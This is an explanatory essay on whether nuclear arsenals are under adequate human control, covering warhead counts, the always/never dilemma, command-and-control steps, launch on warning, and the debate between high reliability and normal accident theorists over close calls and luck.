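# Are nuclear weapons under adequate human control?

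## What it means to control a nuclear weapon

A nuclear weapon releases energy by splitting or fusing atomic nuclei, and a single one can destroy a city. Nine states have nuclear weapons: Russia and the United States, which hold most of them, and China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Governments that acknowledge their arsenals maintain that people control them fully, through chains of command, locks, safety engineering and trained crews. Sceptics point to accidents, false warnings of attack and leaders who might have only minutes to decide whether to launch. The two sides disagree partly about facts, but much of the dispute arises because they use the words "control" and "adequate" in different senses.

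### The arsenals

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts the world total at about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, where armed forces could use them, and the rest were retired and awaiting dismantlement. About 4,012 of the stockpiled warheads were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational aircraft. Of these, between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert, on ballistic missiles that crews could fire at short notice. Nearly all of the warheads on high alert were Russian or American, with smaller numbers in France and Britain.

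The country figures below are for 2026 and come from *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running count by the Federation of American Scientists.

| State | Deployed | Military stockpile | Total, with retired warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
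| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 0, or a few at sea | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |

These figures are estimates, and those for the more secretive states are rough. They are also getting harder to make because New START, the treaty under which Russia and the United States declared their deployed forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and France has stopped publishing its numbers. The world total has fallen from about 70,300 in 1986. But the number of warheads available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year running, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026).

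Where warheads are kept matters at least as much for control as how many there are. Pakistan is thought to store all of its warheads apart from the missiles, and China and India nearly all of theirs. Someone has to fetch a stored warhead and fit it before anyone can fire it, and people may notice a mistake in that time. That delay may now apply to fewer warheads. Kristensen and Korda think that China may now have up to 34 warheads with its operational forces, and that India may have begun to send a few to sea on one submarine.

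### Always and never

The political scientist Peter Feaver named the central problem the always/never dilemma. Feaver (2017) explained it in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, testimony to a US Senate committee. Deterrence, the strategy of preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, requires weapons that always work when the proper authority orders their use, even after a devastating first strike. If an enemy believed that an opening strike could disable the whole arsenal, it would have a strong reason to strike early in a crisis. But the weapons must also never go off by accident or without authority, because one unintended detonation would be a catastrophe and might set off a nuclear war. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* sets out both requirements as official US policy.

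Predelegation shows why "always" and "never" conflict. If a government fears that a surprise attack would kill its leader before the leader could order retaliation, it can give commanders advance permission to fire in stated circumstances, such as the destruction of the capital. This strengthens "always", because killing the leader would no longer prevent retaliation. But it weakens "never", because more people can now start a nuclear war, and one of them might mistake a dead communications line for a destroyed capital in the confusion of battle. Locks have the opposite effect. A permissive action link, a lock that opens only with a code held elsewhere, stops a thief but would also stop a loyal crew that never received the code.

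The political scientist Scott Sagan wrote that US commands "have been asked to do the impossible", in a passage quoted in the blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. States make different compromises, and a state may change its compromise over time. An article in War on the Rocks puts "dead hand" systems, which would ensure a launch in extreme cases, at the far "always" end.

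The trade-off between "always" and "never" is only partial. A command post that can survive an attack strengthens "always", and it probably helps "never" too, because it lets a leader wait. Feaver told the senators that earlier generations had improved one side without damaging the other, though he also thought nobody should ever treat the problem as solved.

### Control on paper and control in fact

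Positive control covers the measures that ensure crews receive an authorised order and carry it out, such as a radio link hardened against nuclear effects. Negative control covers the measures that prevent accidental detonation and unauthorised use, such as a rule that nobody may approach a weapon alone. Hays (2026) matches positive control with "always" and negative control with "never" in *On the Precipice*, a study of US nuclear command.

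US Strategic Command, which directs American nuclear forces, quantifies the reliability of positive control. The Nautilus Institute's *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (2026) reports that an internal instruction defines this reliability as the probability that crews will get a valid launch message and take every step needed to commit the weapon.

A second, independent distinction is between formal and actual control. Formal control depends on who may do what according to law, orders and procedures. In the United States, under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3150.02* (2013), the president is the sole authority for using nuclear weapons. Actual control depends on who or what could in practice cause or prevent a detonation at a given moment. A thief with a working weapon would have actual control but no formal control, while a president whose communications had failed would still have formal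 control but not actual control.

In 1974, formal authority over US nuclear weapons and practical control of them diverged at the top of the government. Davis (2019), in *What Do We Want from the Nuclear Command and Control System?*, recalls that Richard Nixon was drinking heavily, short of sleep and depressed in the last days of his presidency. James Schlesinger, the secretary of defense, told the military not to act on White House orders, especially nuclear ones, unless he or Henry Kissinger, the secretary of state, had cleared them. Schlesinger confirmed this years later. The rule of sole authority gave neither man a veto. Nixon gave no nuclear order, so nobody found out whom the officers would have obeyed. The episode was arguably both a safeguard that worked and a breach of the chain of command.

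Formal and actual control can also differ at lower levels of command. Feaver describes a "paradox of control" in which tighter restrictions by senior commanders risk leaving subordinates unable to do their jobs, and so give them more reason to devise work-arounds that the commanders may not know about. A written procedure is therefore evidence of formal control, but only weak evidence of actual control.

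### From sensor to launch

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, command centres, communications links and procedures used to warn of an attack, decide how to respond and pass orders to nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) separates the authority to direct nuclear forces from the means of exercising it, and NC3 is the means. By some estimates the US network has 250 separate systems, which the armed services added piece by piece over decades. Two primers, *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) and *Defense Primer* (Congressional Research Service, 2026), describe its parts, as does Hays. In outline, a response to a missile attack would have five steps.

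1. Detection. Satellites pick up the infrared signal of a missile's engines within minutes of lift-off. Radars in places such as Alaska, Greenland and Britain then track the missile in mid-flight.
2. Assessment. Officers combine the reports and judge whether an attack is under way. US practice calls for two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one is less likely to pass for an attack.
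3. Decision. Secure links connect the president with military commanders and advisers. They can advise, but the choice is the president's alone.
4. Order. A command centre sends the decision to the forces as an Emergency Action Message, an encrypted directive with codes that prove where it came from. It travels by several routes, including satellite and radio, and aircraft can trail long wire antennas to reach submarines under water.
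5. Execution. Crews in missile launch centres, submarines and bombers check that the message is authentic and carry it out. If an attack has destroyed the launch centres on the ground, a crew in the air can fire the land-based missiles instead.

A real crisis would be less orderly than this sequence. Cortino and Murphy expect the functions to blur together as leaders and operators try to reconcile conflicting reports under time pressure. They would have little time because an intercontinental missile can travel between Russia and the United States in less than thirty minutes.

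### Launch on warning

Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack and before any warhead has landed. All five steps then have to fit inside the flight time of the incoming missiles.

States keep the option mainly because silos are fixed targets. A modern missile can carry several warheads and aim each at a different target, and Kristensen and Korda note that one such missile can destroy the missiles in up to ten silos. A government that waits could therefore lose much of its land-based force to a much smaller number of attacking missiles. Davis, who worked on nuclear forces in the Pentagon during the Cold War and calls the option launch under attack, recalls a second argument, that nobody could be sure NC3 would still function after a first strike. Russia and the United States have insisted for decades that they need missiles on high alert because of their vulnerability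 to a first strike, and China is now developing a similar posture.

A missile on high alert is ready to launch, but the leader can still choose whether to launch on warning of an attack. Britain keeps a missile submarine on patrol at all times, and its crew can wait because an attacker would struggle to find it.

The drawback of the option is that a leader must act on sensor data alone. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2019), a think tank, set out four possible outcomes, since the attack may be real or false and the president may launch or hold back. Two of these are errors: doubt may leave a real attack unanswered, or the president may answer a false one with missiles that nobody can recall. Readiness to fire quickly makes the first error less likely but the second more likely. The Carnegie analysts think that presidents wrongly see only two choices, immediate launch or nothing, and propose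 a third, deciding while under attack.

Whether a country needs the option to launch on warning depends largely on whether it could still retaliate after a first strike. Davis reports that, according to the most credible assessment of the mid-1980s, the United States could still retaliate massively, though perhaps less coherently. Davis would therefore keep launch on warning only as an option under extreme alert, arguing that a response to a surprise attack could reasonably wait many hours. That seems right for a country with missile submarines hidden at sea, provided that orders can still reach them. A country whose forces are mostly in silos or garrisons has more to lose by waiting.

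### Four different failures

The term "accidental nuclear war" covers at least four different failures, and a measure against one may do nothing to prevent another.

An accidental detonation is one that nobody intends, such as one set off by a bomber crash, a fire that reaches a warhead, or a lightning strike. Preventing it depends mostly on the weapon's design, which has to work even when nobody is there to intervene.

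Unauthorised use is the deliberate detonation or launch of a weapon by someone without the authority to do so, such as a thief, a rogue officer or a crew acting without orders. Locks, guards, staff screening and two-person rules are meant to prevent it. Predelegation blurs the boundary between authorised and unauthorised use, because a commander who fires within permission given in advance is acting with authority, even if the president never wanted the war.

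A false warning can lead to an authorised use of nuclear weapons. Sensors or analysts report an attack that is not happening, the leader believes the report and gives the order, and the crews do what they trained to do. Better locks would not help because the order is genuine, and excellent positive control would make the outcome worse by ensuring that the mistaken order got through. The remedies are better warning and more time to decide.

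The last failure is an authorised use by a leader whose judgement has failed through drink, illness, panic or delusion. More accurate sensors would not prevent this, because the leader may give the order after an accurate warning of attack, or with no warning at all. Someone else would have to be able to refuse or delay the order.

Negative control, as officials usually define it, covers only the first two failures. Cortino and Murphy's definition of "never" is typical in ruling out any launch or detonation that lacks presidential authority or results from an accident. That definition still permits a launch on a mistaken or deranged order from the president. Davis similarly complains that a decision to use nuclear weapons should be legitimate, rational and well informed, but most work on NC3 has gone into carrying out whatever the president decides.

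The last two failures can also make each other worse. In *Loose Cannons* (2020), Blair, a former missile launch officer, argues that an unchecked president and an unstable nuclear posture, including launch on warning, create a compound risk. The concern extends beyond the United States. In SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), Korda warns that leaders in increasingly authoritarian nuclear states may neither receive accurate information in a crisis nor act rationally on it.

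### What "adequate" could mean

The easiest standard to apply is that no disaster has happened so far, but this standard is also easy to meet. A system with a one per cent chance of disaster each year would have about a 90 per cent chance of getting through a decade without one. No nuclear weapon has ever exploded by accident or without authority. Feaver told the Senate that there had been "far too many close calls" (events that might have led to an unintended detonation or launch but did not), though he agreed that none had ended in a truly catastrophic nuclear accident.

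A stricter standard limits the probability of disaster per year. Small differences in that probability become large over decades. If the yearly probability *p* is constant and each year is independent of the others, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Over fifty years, a yearly probability of 1 per cent gives about a 39 per cent chance of at least one disaster, and a yearly probability of 0.1 per cent gives about a 5 per cent chance.

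The United States already uses numerical limits of this kind for warhead design. The Department of Defense allows a probability of premature nuclear detonation of at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million per accident. If all of the roughly 3,700 warheads in the US stockpile just met the first limit, the chance that any would ever detonate prematurely in normal conditions would be at most about one in 270,000. These limits are demanding, but they cover accidental detonation, not the chance that a president will act on a false warning. It is hard to see how engineers could test whether a limit on that chance had been met.

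A third standard is that safety must not depend on luck. Nuclear luck is the part of a good outcome that did not come from anyone's control or from safeguards working as designed. Under this standard, a close call counts in the system's favour if a safeguard prevented harm, but against it if harm was avoided only because of where something fell or who happened to be on duty.

The fourth standard is that decisions should be accountable as well as safe. At the 2017 Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing where Feaver testified, Senator Ben Cardin said voters at town hall meetings were increasingly asking whether the president can really order a nuclear attack "without any controls". Some of the reforms Feaver listed address that concern, such as having other cabinet members certify a launch order, or having the president consult Congress first in specified situations. Better sensors and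 locks do not, because the voters were asking who should hold the power to begin a nuclear war, and that question would remain even if every machine in the system worked perfectly.

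## The case that control is adequate

No nuclear weapon has detonated by accident or without authorisation since 1945. People who think control is adequate attribute this to safeguards built in layers, so that one failure is not enough to cause a detonation, and to organisations that have learned from their accidents. They add that because nuclear weapons are so destructive, leaders take more care with them than with any other weapon. They see most close calls as evidence that the system works, since something went wrong and something else caught it.

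The record of non-use covers many weapons as well as many years. The Soviet arsenal alone grew to tens of thousands of warheads, with thousands on alert (Podvig 2025, *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*). The record would also have surprised the many people in 1945 who feared that without a ban or international control, the world would soon fall into nuclear war (*Just Like Yesterday*, 2023). The world got neither, and no state has used a nuclear weapon since. How much this record can prove is a hard question, so those who argue that control is adequate need to explain why no weapon has been used.

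### Safeguards in layers

*All the King's Weapons* (2025), Knight-Boyle's study of US launch authority for the Federation of American Scientists, describes the safeguards against a rogue officer firing a Minuteman, the American land-based missile. Five two-officer crews jointly control a squadron of 50 missiles. The codes that unlock the missiles arrive with the launch order, which the crew checks against a sealed card from a locked safe. Both officers must then turn their keys at the same moment, which counts as one "vote", and a launch requires votes from two crews. A rogue officer would therefore need codes held elsewhere, a willing partner and a second willing crew.

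Knight-Boyle, a critic of the president's sole authority to order a nuclear strike, rates the chance of a launch without a presidential order as extremely low. Because she is a critic, her assessment is stronger evidence than the same statement from an official.

If three layered safeguards fail independently, and each fails once in every hundred times it is needed, all three fail together once in a million times. But if a single cause, such as a power cut or a shared software fault, can disable all three, the probability that they fail together may be close to the probability of that cause. The American rule that two different kinds of sensor should report an attack is based on the same reasoning.

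### High reliability theory

Layers of equipment still need people to run them, and people get tired, bored and careless. The main academic support for optimism about these operators is high reliability theory, the view that well-run organisations can operate dangerous technology almost without serious failure. It came out of 1980s research by Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts at the University of California, Berkeley. Earlier studies had generally concluded that most organisations doing complex and hazardous work under severe time pressure would "fail spectacularly at some point", as Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) put it in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. The Berkeley group studied organisations that did such work and seemed to avoid such failures.

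Their best-known case was the aircraft carrier. Jets land on a short, moving deck crowded with fuel, munitions and other aircraft, and much of the crew is young and soon moves to other postings. Yet serious accidents are rare. One reason, according to Rochlin and colleagues, is that even the most junior sailor on deck has the authority and the duty to halt flying on seeing a danger. Roberts (1990), in *Some Characteristics of One Type of High Reliability Organization*, proposed that an organisation counts as high-reliability if it could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times and did not.

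*High reliability organizations* (2019) uses a summary of high reliability theory by the political scientist Scott Sagan, who became the theory's leading critic in the nuclear field. The summary lists four conditions, and defenders can point to something in the American nuclear forces that corresponds to each.

- **Leaders make safety a priority**, and accept its costs in money and performance. The numerical limits on accidental detonation that the Department of Defense sets for warheads are an example.
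- **Redundancy** means that people and equipment back each other up, as with the two officers in a launch crew or the two kinds of sensor.
- **Training and culture** keep staff in constant practice and alert to trouble. Robert Kehler, a retired general who led US Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he sometimes ran his staff through scenarios that appeared nowhere in their planning guidance. He wanted them to get used to surprise, having concluded that the attacks of September 11, 2001 were partly a failure of imagination.
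- **Learning by trial and error** means that the organisation changes its practice after mishaps, including small ones.

The history of predelegation is a fair example of such learning. During the Cold War presidents gave some American commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, then gradually took it back because, in Kehler's words, "the risks outweighed the benefits". The last formal permission seems to have ended in 1992. It had allowed the head of North American air defence to use low-yield weapons against an attack if repeated attempts to reach civilian leaders failed. By 1997 the Pentagon had also finished fitting coded controls to submarine missiles, so that crews out of contact could no longer launch them on their own. But the process took decades, and Knight-Boyle attributes part of it to better technology, because faster forces and better warning had made advance permission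 less useful.

The theory fits the handling of nuclear weapons better than the decision to use them. Crews have moved, guarded and serviced warheads often enough to pass Roberts's test, and they have had plenty of small mishaps to learn from. Nobody has had comparable practice at deciding whether to answer a reported nuclear attack. The only substitute is exercises, which everyone taking part knows are exercises. The comparison with the carrier is also weaker further down the chain of command. A sailor who halts flying can see the deck, but a missile officer in an underground bunker knows almost nothing about why an order has come.

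### Why leaders might be careful

Good organisations could not prevent a war that a leader chose to start. On that risk, optimists cite Kenneth Waltz, an international relations theorist who argued that nuclear weapons themselves make leaders careful. Leaders often misjudge their chances in conventional wars but can hope to survive a defeat, whereas a misjudgement between nuclear powers could destroy the country. Gavin (2020), in *How Dangerous?*, summarises the view of Waltz, Robert Jervis and others that very few political goals are worth a nuclear war, so states may press their claims but will back off far short of one.

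The argument does not require leaders to be wise. Suppose a leader would gain *G* from an aggressive move, or lose *L* if it brought nuclear retaliation, which has probability *q*. The move is worth making only if (1 − *q*)*G* > *qL*, or *q* < *G*/(*G* + *L*). If the leader thinks the loss would be a thousand times greater than the gain, a risk of about 0.1 per cent is enough to deter, so a leader could misjudge the odds badly and still hold back. *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018) reports that Waltz put the probability of nuclear war near zero for this reason.

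Waltz's argument is about leaders deciding whether to start a war. A leader who believes a false warning thinks the enemy has already attacked, and so is no longer deciding whether to provoke retaliation. Mutual caution can still help, because it makes a real attack unlikely and a warning therefore harder to believe. Suppose, purely for illustration, that on an ordinary day the chance of a real surprise attack is one in ten million and the chance that sensors wrongly report one is one in ten thousand. A warning that day is then about a thousand times more likely to be false than true. If a crisis raises the daily chance of a real attack to one in a thousand, the same warning is ten times more likely to be true than false. Mutual caution therefore seems to protect less well against false alarms in a crisis than in quiet times.

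Scholars also dispute whether nuclear weapons reliably frighten leaders. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) finds little agreement on how such crises work, although many scholars share Waltz's view that the weapons suppress the temptation to escalate. *The unbearable lightness of luck* (Pelopidas, 2017) draws on previously unused primary material about the 1962 Cuban missile crisis to challenge the assumption that nuclear weapons automatically produce fear and therefore restraint. If leaders differ in how much they fear the weapons, the protection Waltz expected from that fear will also vary.

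### Tertrais's survey of close calls

The French strategist Bruno Tertrais tested the optimistic view on the cases people usually cite against it. Tertrais works at the Fondation pour la recherche stratégique, a Paris research institute, and sat on the presidential commission that prepared France's defence White Paper in 2007 and 2008. He is also a committed defender of deterrence, and one chapter of Tertrais (2018) is titled "Nuclear Deterrence Works".

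*"On the brink"—really?* (Tertrais, 2017) challenges the common claim that the world has repeatedly come close to nuclear catastrophe through errors, false alarms or deliberate acts, and escaped by luck. Tertrais reviewed dozens of known episodes since 1945. Twelve were technical incidents, and the rest were alleged nuclear crises, where the supposed danger was what governments might choose to do. He concluded that the people in charge of nuclear weapons had been responsible, prudent and careful, "with rare exceptions". He judged that the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant".

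Tertrais's scale uses words rather than probabilities and relies heavily on how the people in charge behaved. A crisis counts as distant if leaders never seriously moved towards using the weapons, however alarming it looked from outside. This is a reasonable correction to lists that treat every threat and computer fault as nearly causing nuclear war. But each verdict depends on reconstructing what people intended, often from memories recorded decades later.

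Baum and colleagues define closeness more exactly, as the gap between the current inclination of a state, or an officer able to fire, to use nuclear weapons and the threshold at which it would do so. Historians can observe neither directly. For example, accounts differ about a Soviet submarine captain during the Cuban missile crisis. Some say he ordered a nuclear torpedo readied and a fellow officer refused to allow the launch. Others say he lost his temper, calmed down and never came close to firing. Baum and colleagues compiled 60 historical incidents, more than Tertrais did, but declined to say how close any of them came to nuclear use because experts disagree.

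The list of known cases is also incomplete. Bennett, a political scientist who has studied how to estimate nuclear risk from past cases, warns that secrecy biases the list and that there were presumably more close calls than the public record shows. A survey like Tertrais's will include few episodes from states that hide their mistakes. Tertrais's survey gives good reason to doubt that the world was on the brink of nuclear war dozens of times, but less reason to dismiss the "rare exceptions", because one imprudent person with nuclear weapons at the wrong moment could cause a catastrophe.

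### The charge of alarmism

Some scholars say that many people doubt the prudence of those in charge because writers and governments have inflated the danger. Gavin, a historian, says that the last real threat of thermonuclear war was arguably the Cuban missile crisis, yet the rhetoric of fear has continued while the threat has shrunk. Gavin also thinks this fear does harm, and says it largely drove the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. An essay from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, describes how students at Brown University voted in the 1980s to ask their health service to stockpile suicide pills for use after a nuclear attack. The essay calls such reactions prudence that had turned into "near hysteria".

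Gavin's complaint is mainly about the spread of nuclear weapons to new states and Washington's efforts to stop it. Evidence that people exaggerated that danger does not show that existing arsenals are under good control. The Cato essay even grants that a healthy fear of nuclear weapons improved strategic and safety practices. If so, some of the people who worried helped produce the record that now makes their fears seem exaggerated.

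Although Gavin criticizes alarmism, he also criticizes the optimists. He writes that "we don't really know why we have never had a thermonuclear war", and complains of colleagues who think deterrence theory has settled the matter. In the archives, he finds that officials almost always carry out the president's decisions on war and peace. But he also recounts how James Schlesinger, as secretary of defense in the 1970s, opened the nuclear war plan and was stunned to find the rigid, massive strike that everyone thought the Kennedy administration had discarded a decade earlier.

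### What former officials say

The most direct assurances come from people who have worked inside the system. In July 2025, Knight-Boyle asked Kehler and Greg Weaver, a former senior nuclear planner on the Joint Staff, whether an unstable president could wake up one day and start a nuclear war. Kehler called it "the most unlikely of the most unlikely scenarios". Weaver said, "You can't just start a nuclear war because you feel like it".

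Their confidence rests on what would happen after the call. If no attack were under way, the officers at the command centre would have no need to hurry. Kehler expects that they would first ask the president what was going on, bring senior advisers into a conference and establish whether there was any reason to discuss nuclear weapons at all. He himself would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and whether vital national interests were at stake. The officers would also have a legal duty to refuse an unlawful order.

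Both men acknowledged that this protection has limits. Kehler could not imagine officers complying with an illegal order, but conceded that it was theoretically possible. Weaver saw little protection against a president who became erratic during a war. In wartime, an order would come with a plausible reason, and the president would have much more legal freedom to give it. The assurances are therefore weaker in war, when a nuclear order is most likely, than for an order out of the blue, which few people expect.

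### What the view has to show

The case that control is adequate depends on showing that safeguards, more than luck, stopped the known incidents. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues instead that the world has been lucky and that individuals prevented disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying protocol.

Whether a close call supports the case for adequate control depends on what prevented a disaster, whether anyone had designed it to do so, and how many other barriers were still in place. An incident supports the case if a fault got past one safeguard and the next one caught it with two more in reserve, but not if it ended well because of the weather or because a particular officer happened to be on shift. Counting close calls will not settle the disagreement, because both sides accept that the disasters did not happen.

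The difficult cases are those in which a person used judgement. High reliability theorists can fairly count a carrier sailor who stops a landing as part of the system, because the navy trains and authorizes sailors to do that. It is much harder to justify counting an officer who averts a disaster by breaking the rules, unless another officer in the same position would probably have done the same.

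## The case that control is inadequate

People who think control is inadequate usually accept that most of those in charge of nuclear weapons are careful and competent, but doubt that this is enough. Weiner (2023) notes that accounts of nuclear mishaps routinely suggest that deterrence fails "safe", with cooler heads prevailing, technical safeguards working, and leaders holding fire by default. The alternative is that these mishaps ended well by coincidence, and a sociological theory of accidents gives a reason to take that seriously.

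### Normal accidents

Normal accident theory, the view that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled, grew out of the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. In his encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal*, Charles Perrow, the sociologist who founded the theory, describes four failures that coincided there. Three had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one of them on its own. Together, they produced correct but misleading readings, and the operators did what they had learned to do, which made matters worse. More than half of the reactor core melted, and the rest might have melted too if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what the others had missed.

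Perrow traces such accidents to two properties of a system. Interactive complexity means parts can affect one another in ways that designers did not plan and operators cannot readily see. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex in this sense, because failures in different stages can interact. On an assembly line, a failure in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with one at the end. Tight coupling means there is little slack. Steps must follow a fixed order without delay, only one method works, and nobody can improvise a substitute for a missing part. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can reverse a bad decision. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and people can understand why it fails.

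Complexity prevents planners from listing the dangerous combinations of failures in advance. If the US nuclear command network has 250 separate systems, as some estimates suggest, planners could study each of the 250 single failures, but there are also 31,125 possible pairs of failures and about 2.6 million sets of three. Nearly all of these combinations would be harmless, but nobody could test them all to find the dangerous ones. If a dangerous combination occurs, tight coupling leaves operators no time to work out what is happening.

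A system that is both complex and tightly coupled also needs both central and local authority, which conflict. Its fast, fixed processes need central direction, but only people close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults. Perrow found no clear way to meet both needs without massive redesign. Governments have mostly chosen central control of nuclear weapons, although a junior officer at a screen may be the person best placed to notice that a warning looks wrong.

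In this theory, a "normal" accident is one that is inherent in the system, and Perrow expects such accidents to be rare. He does not count Bhopal, Chernobyl or the loss of the space shuttle Challenger among them, because in each case people made large, avoidable mistakes. High reliability theorists could take some encouragement from that, since better management might have prevented all three, but the managers in charge did not prevent them.

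### Sagan's test of the two theories

Perrow's chart of hazardous activities places nuclear weapons accidents close to nuclear power plants, in the corner for complex and tightly coupled systems. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used declassified archives to examine how safe American nuclear forces had been. Sagan's conference abstract on the same research, *Limits of safety*, names three conditions that limit the safety of any organisation managing nuclear weapons: complexity, tight coupling and its members' self-interest.

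Complexity can turn safeguards into hazards. Extra safety devices often create hidden common-mode failures, in which a single cause disables or misleads several safeguards at once. Backups can also connect previously separate systems. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an air base in Wisconsin, the linked alarm gave the signal for war instead, and pilots rushed to their aircraft before an officer drove onto the runway to stop them. The guard's mistake and the faulty alarm would each have mattered little alone, but a network meant to protect the bases combined them. The bomber that crashed near Thule, Greenland, in 1968 was also a backup, monitoring an early-warning radar. If it had crashed on the radar base itself, the crash could have looked like an attack.

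Tight coupling then means that when one system fails, others quickly follow. The pilots in Wisconsin moved fast because their job was to be airborne before any bombs could land. A slower force would have had more time to learn that the intruder was a bear.

Self-interest limits what an organisation learns from accidents. In Perrow's summary of Sagan's findings, group interests made training ineffective, often prevented learning from accidents and sometimes led people to draw counterproductive lessons. A later episode fits this pattern. *Too Close for Comfort*, a Chatham House study by Lewis, Williams and colleagues (2014), recounts how airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber in August 2007. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and nobody missed the warheads for 36 hours. The rules required three further checks by three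 different groups, but the groups did not carry them out. Separate checks add little protection if the same lax habits affect all of them. The air force had already identified similar lapses on at least four occasions. Robert Gates, the defense secretary, told staff at Minot in 2008 that there was no room for error. In 2013 the base received a "D" for its safety record, and 17 officers lost their authority to launch missiles. These were missile officers, not the bomber staff of 2007, and the air force insisted that other safeguards had kept the missiles safe throughout.

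Sagan treated the two theories as rival predictions about how such organisations behave.

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Backup devices | Make the whole more reliable than its parts | Add complexity and can themselves cause accidents |
| Safety | Comes first when leaders insist on it | Competes with output, group interests and "macho" values |
| After a mishap | The organisation learns and changes its practice | People protect themselves and may draw the wrong lessons |

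The absence of a nuclear disaster is consistent with both theories, because high reliability theorists expect success and normal accident theorists expect disasters to be rare. Sagan therefore compared each theory with the accidents and near misses he had found. By Perrow's account, high reliability theory fared worse. Perrow favors normal accident theory, but this was a hard test for it, because American nuclear forces, with their strict discipline and ample money, came close to meeting the conditions that high reliability theorists set.

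Sagan still gave the military credit. In the book's closing passage, which *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* reproduces, he wrote that the organisations controlling US nuclear forces in the Cold War had "more success than we should have reasonably expected". He attributed the problems to inherent limits on organisational safety rather than incompetence. This is slightly awkward for normal accident theory, because if the forces did better than the theory gave reason to expect, either they were lucky or some of the practices that high reliability theorists admire were working.

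In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) argue for moving past both normal accident theory and high reliability theory and analyzing the whole system. They think the high reliability findings have limited use for complex, high-risk technology. One reason to agree is that a reliable system can still be unsafe, as when a dependable network delivers an order based on a false alarm.

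### Luck

If nuclear organisations are less safe than they look, something else must explain why there has been no disaster. Perrow noticed the same puzzle in industry. Hundreds of chemical plants had the potential to kill as many people as the gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands, but no other plant has done so. The US government later counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the other conditions for such a catastrophe were missing. These include a crowded neighbourhood that receives no warning and the right wind, which no plant manager controls.

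Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, applies similar reasoning to nuclear weapons. His article on the limits of control, *Power, luck, and scholarly responsibility at the end of the world(s)* (2020), presents the first distinctive definition of nuclear luck, which includes failures of control that happened to help as well as events outside anyone's control.

Failures in nuclear control are easy to overlook when they happen to reduce the danger. In November 1983 NATO held Able Archer, an exercise that simulated a nuclear attack on the Soviet bloc. Soviet intelligence analysts received warnings that war might be imminent but apparently did not pass them to the political leadership. Lewis and colleagues quote a historian who attributes this to either "common sense or incompetence". If it was incompetence, the world was safer because the Soviet warning system broke down.

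In earlier work on the Cuban missile crisis, Pelopidas blamed overconfidence about nuclear crises on failures to learn from past ones. Scholars have extrapolated from theory instead of checking the documents, and the death of the last senior witness of the crisis has made this worse. Pelopidas found some of these failures especially pronounced in France. Lewis and colleagues add that people reason from what they already know, so they dismiss near misses as non-events and forget them. Nuclear organisations also tend to blame accidents on culture, and therefore on individuals, which spares them from examining their own structure.

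The argument from luck has its own weakness, because calling an escape lucky is a claim about what would otherwise have happened, which nobody can observe. An exercise that alarmed some Soviet officers might have led to war if the analysts had reported it, or the next official might have thrown the report away. Luck and control can also be hard to separate over time. Kalanyos argues in *What Luck Has to Do With It* that the lucky escapes of the early 1980s later shaped American and Soviet decision-making, so luck may have become part of how the two countries controlled their weapons in the following decade.

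### The Chatham House cases

Lewis and colleagues, including Pelopidas, compiled 13 cases from 1962 to 2002 in which someone contemplated using nuclear weapons and they were nearly used through misjudgement or misperception. Three come from the Cuban missile crisis and a fourth from the weeks after it. Others involve faulty warning equipment, the failed Soviet coup of 1991, a research rocket that Russian radar operators took for a missile, and two confrontations between India and Pakistan.

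This rule excludes accidents involving the weapons themselves, missing nuclear material, and the Berlin crisis of 1961, which was judged to have been driven by deliberate manoeuvring. The list therefore consists of mistakes about what an adversary was doing, and it overlaps only partly with the episodes Tertrais reviewed.

The study's clearest example of someone who averted disaster by breaking protocol is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 reported a satellite warning of American missiles as a false alarm without being certain that it was one. Other people credited in the study did not obviously break a rule. For example, Charles Maultsby, an American pilot who strayed into Soviet airspace during the Cuban missile crisis, realised his mistake and found his way out. The study gives good evidence that individual judgement mattered, but weaker evidence that disobedience was common.

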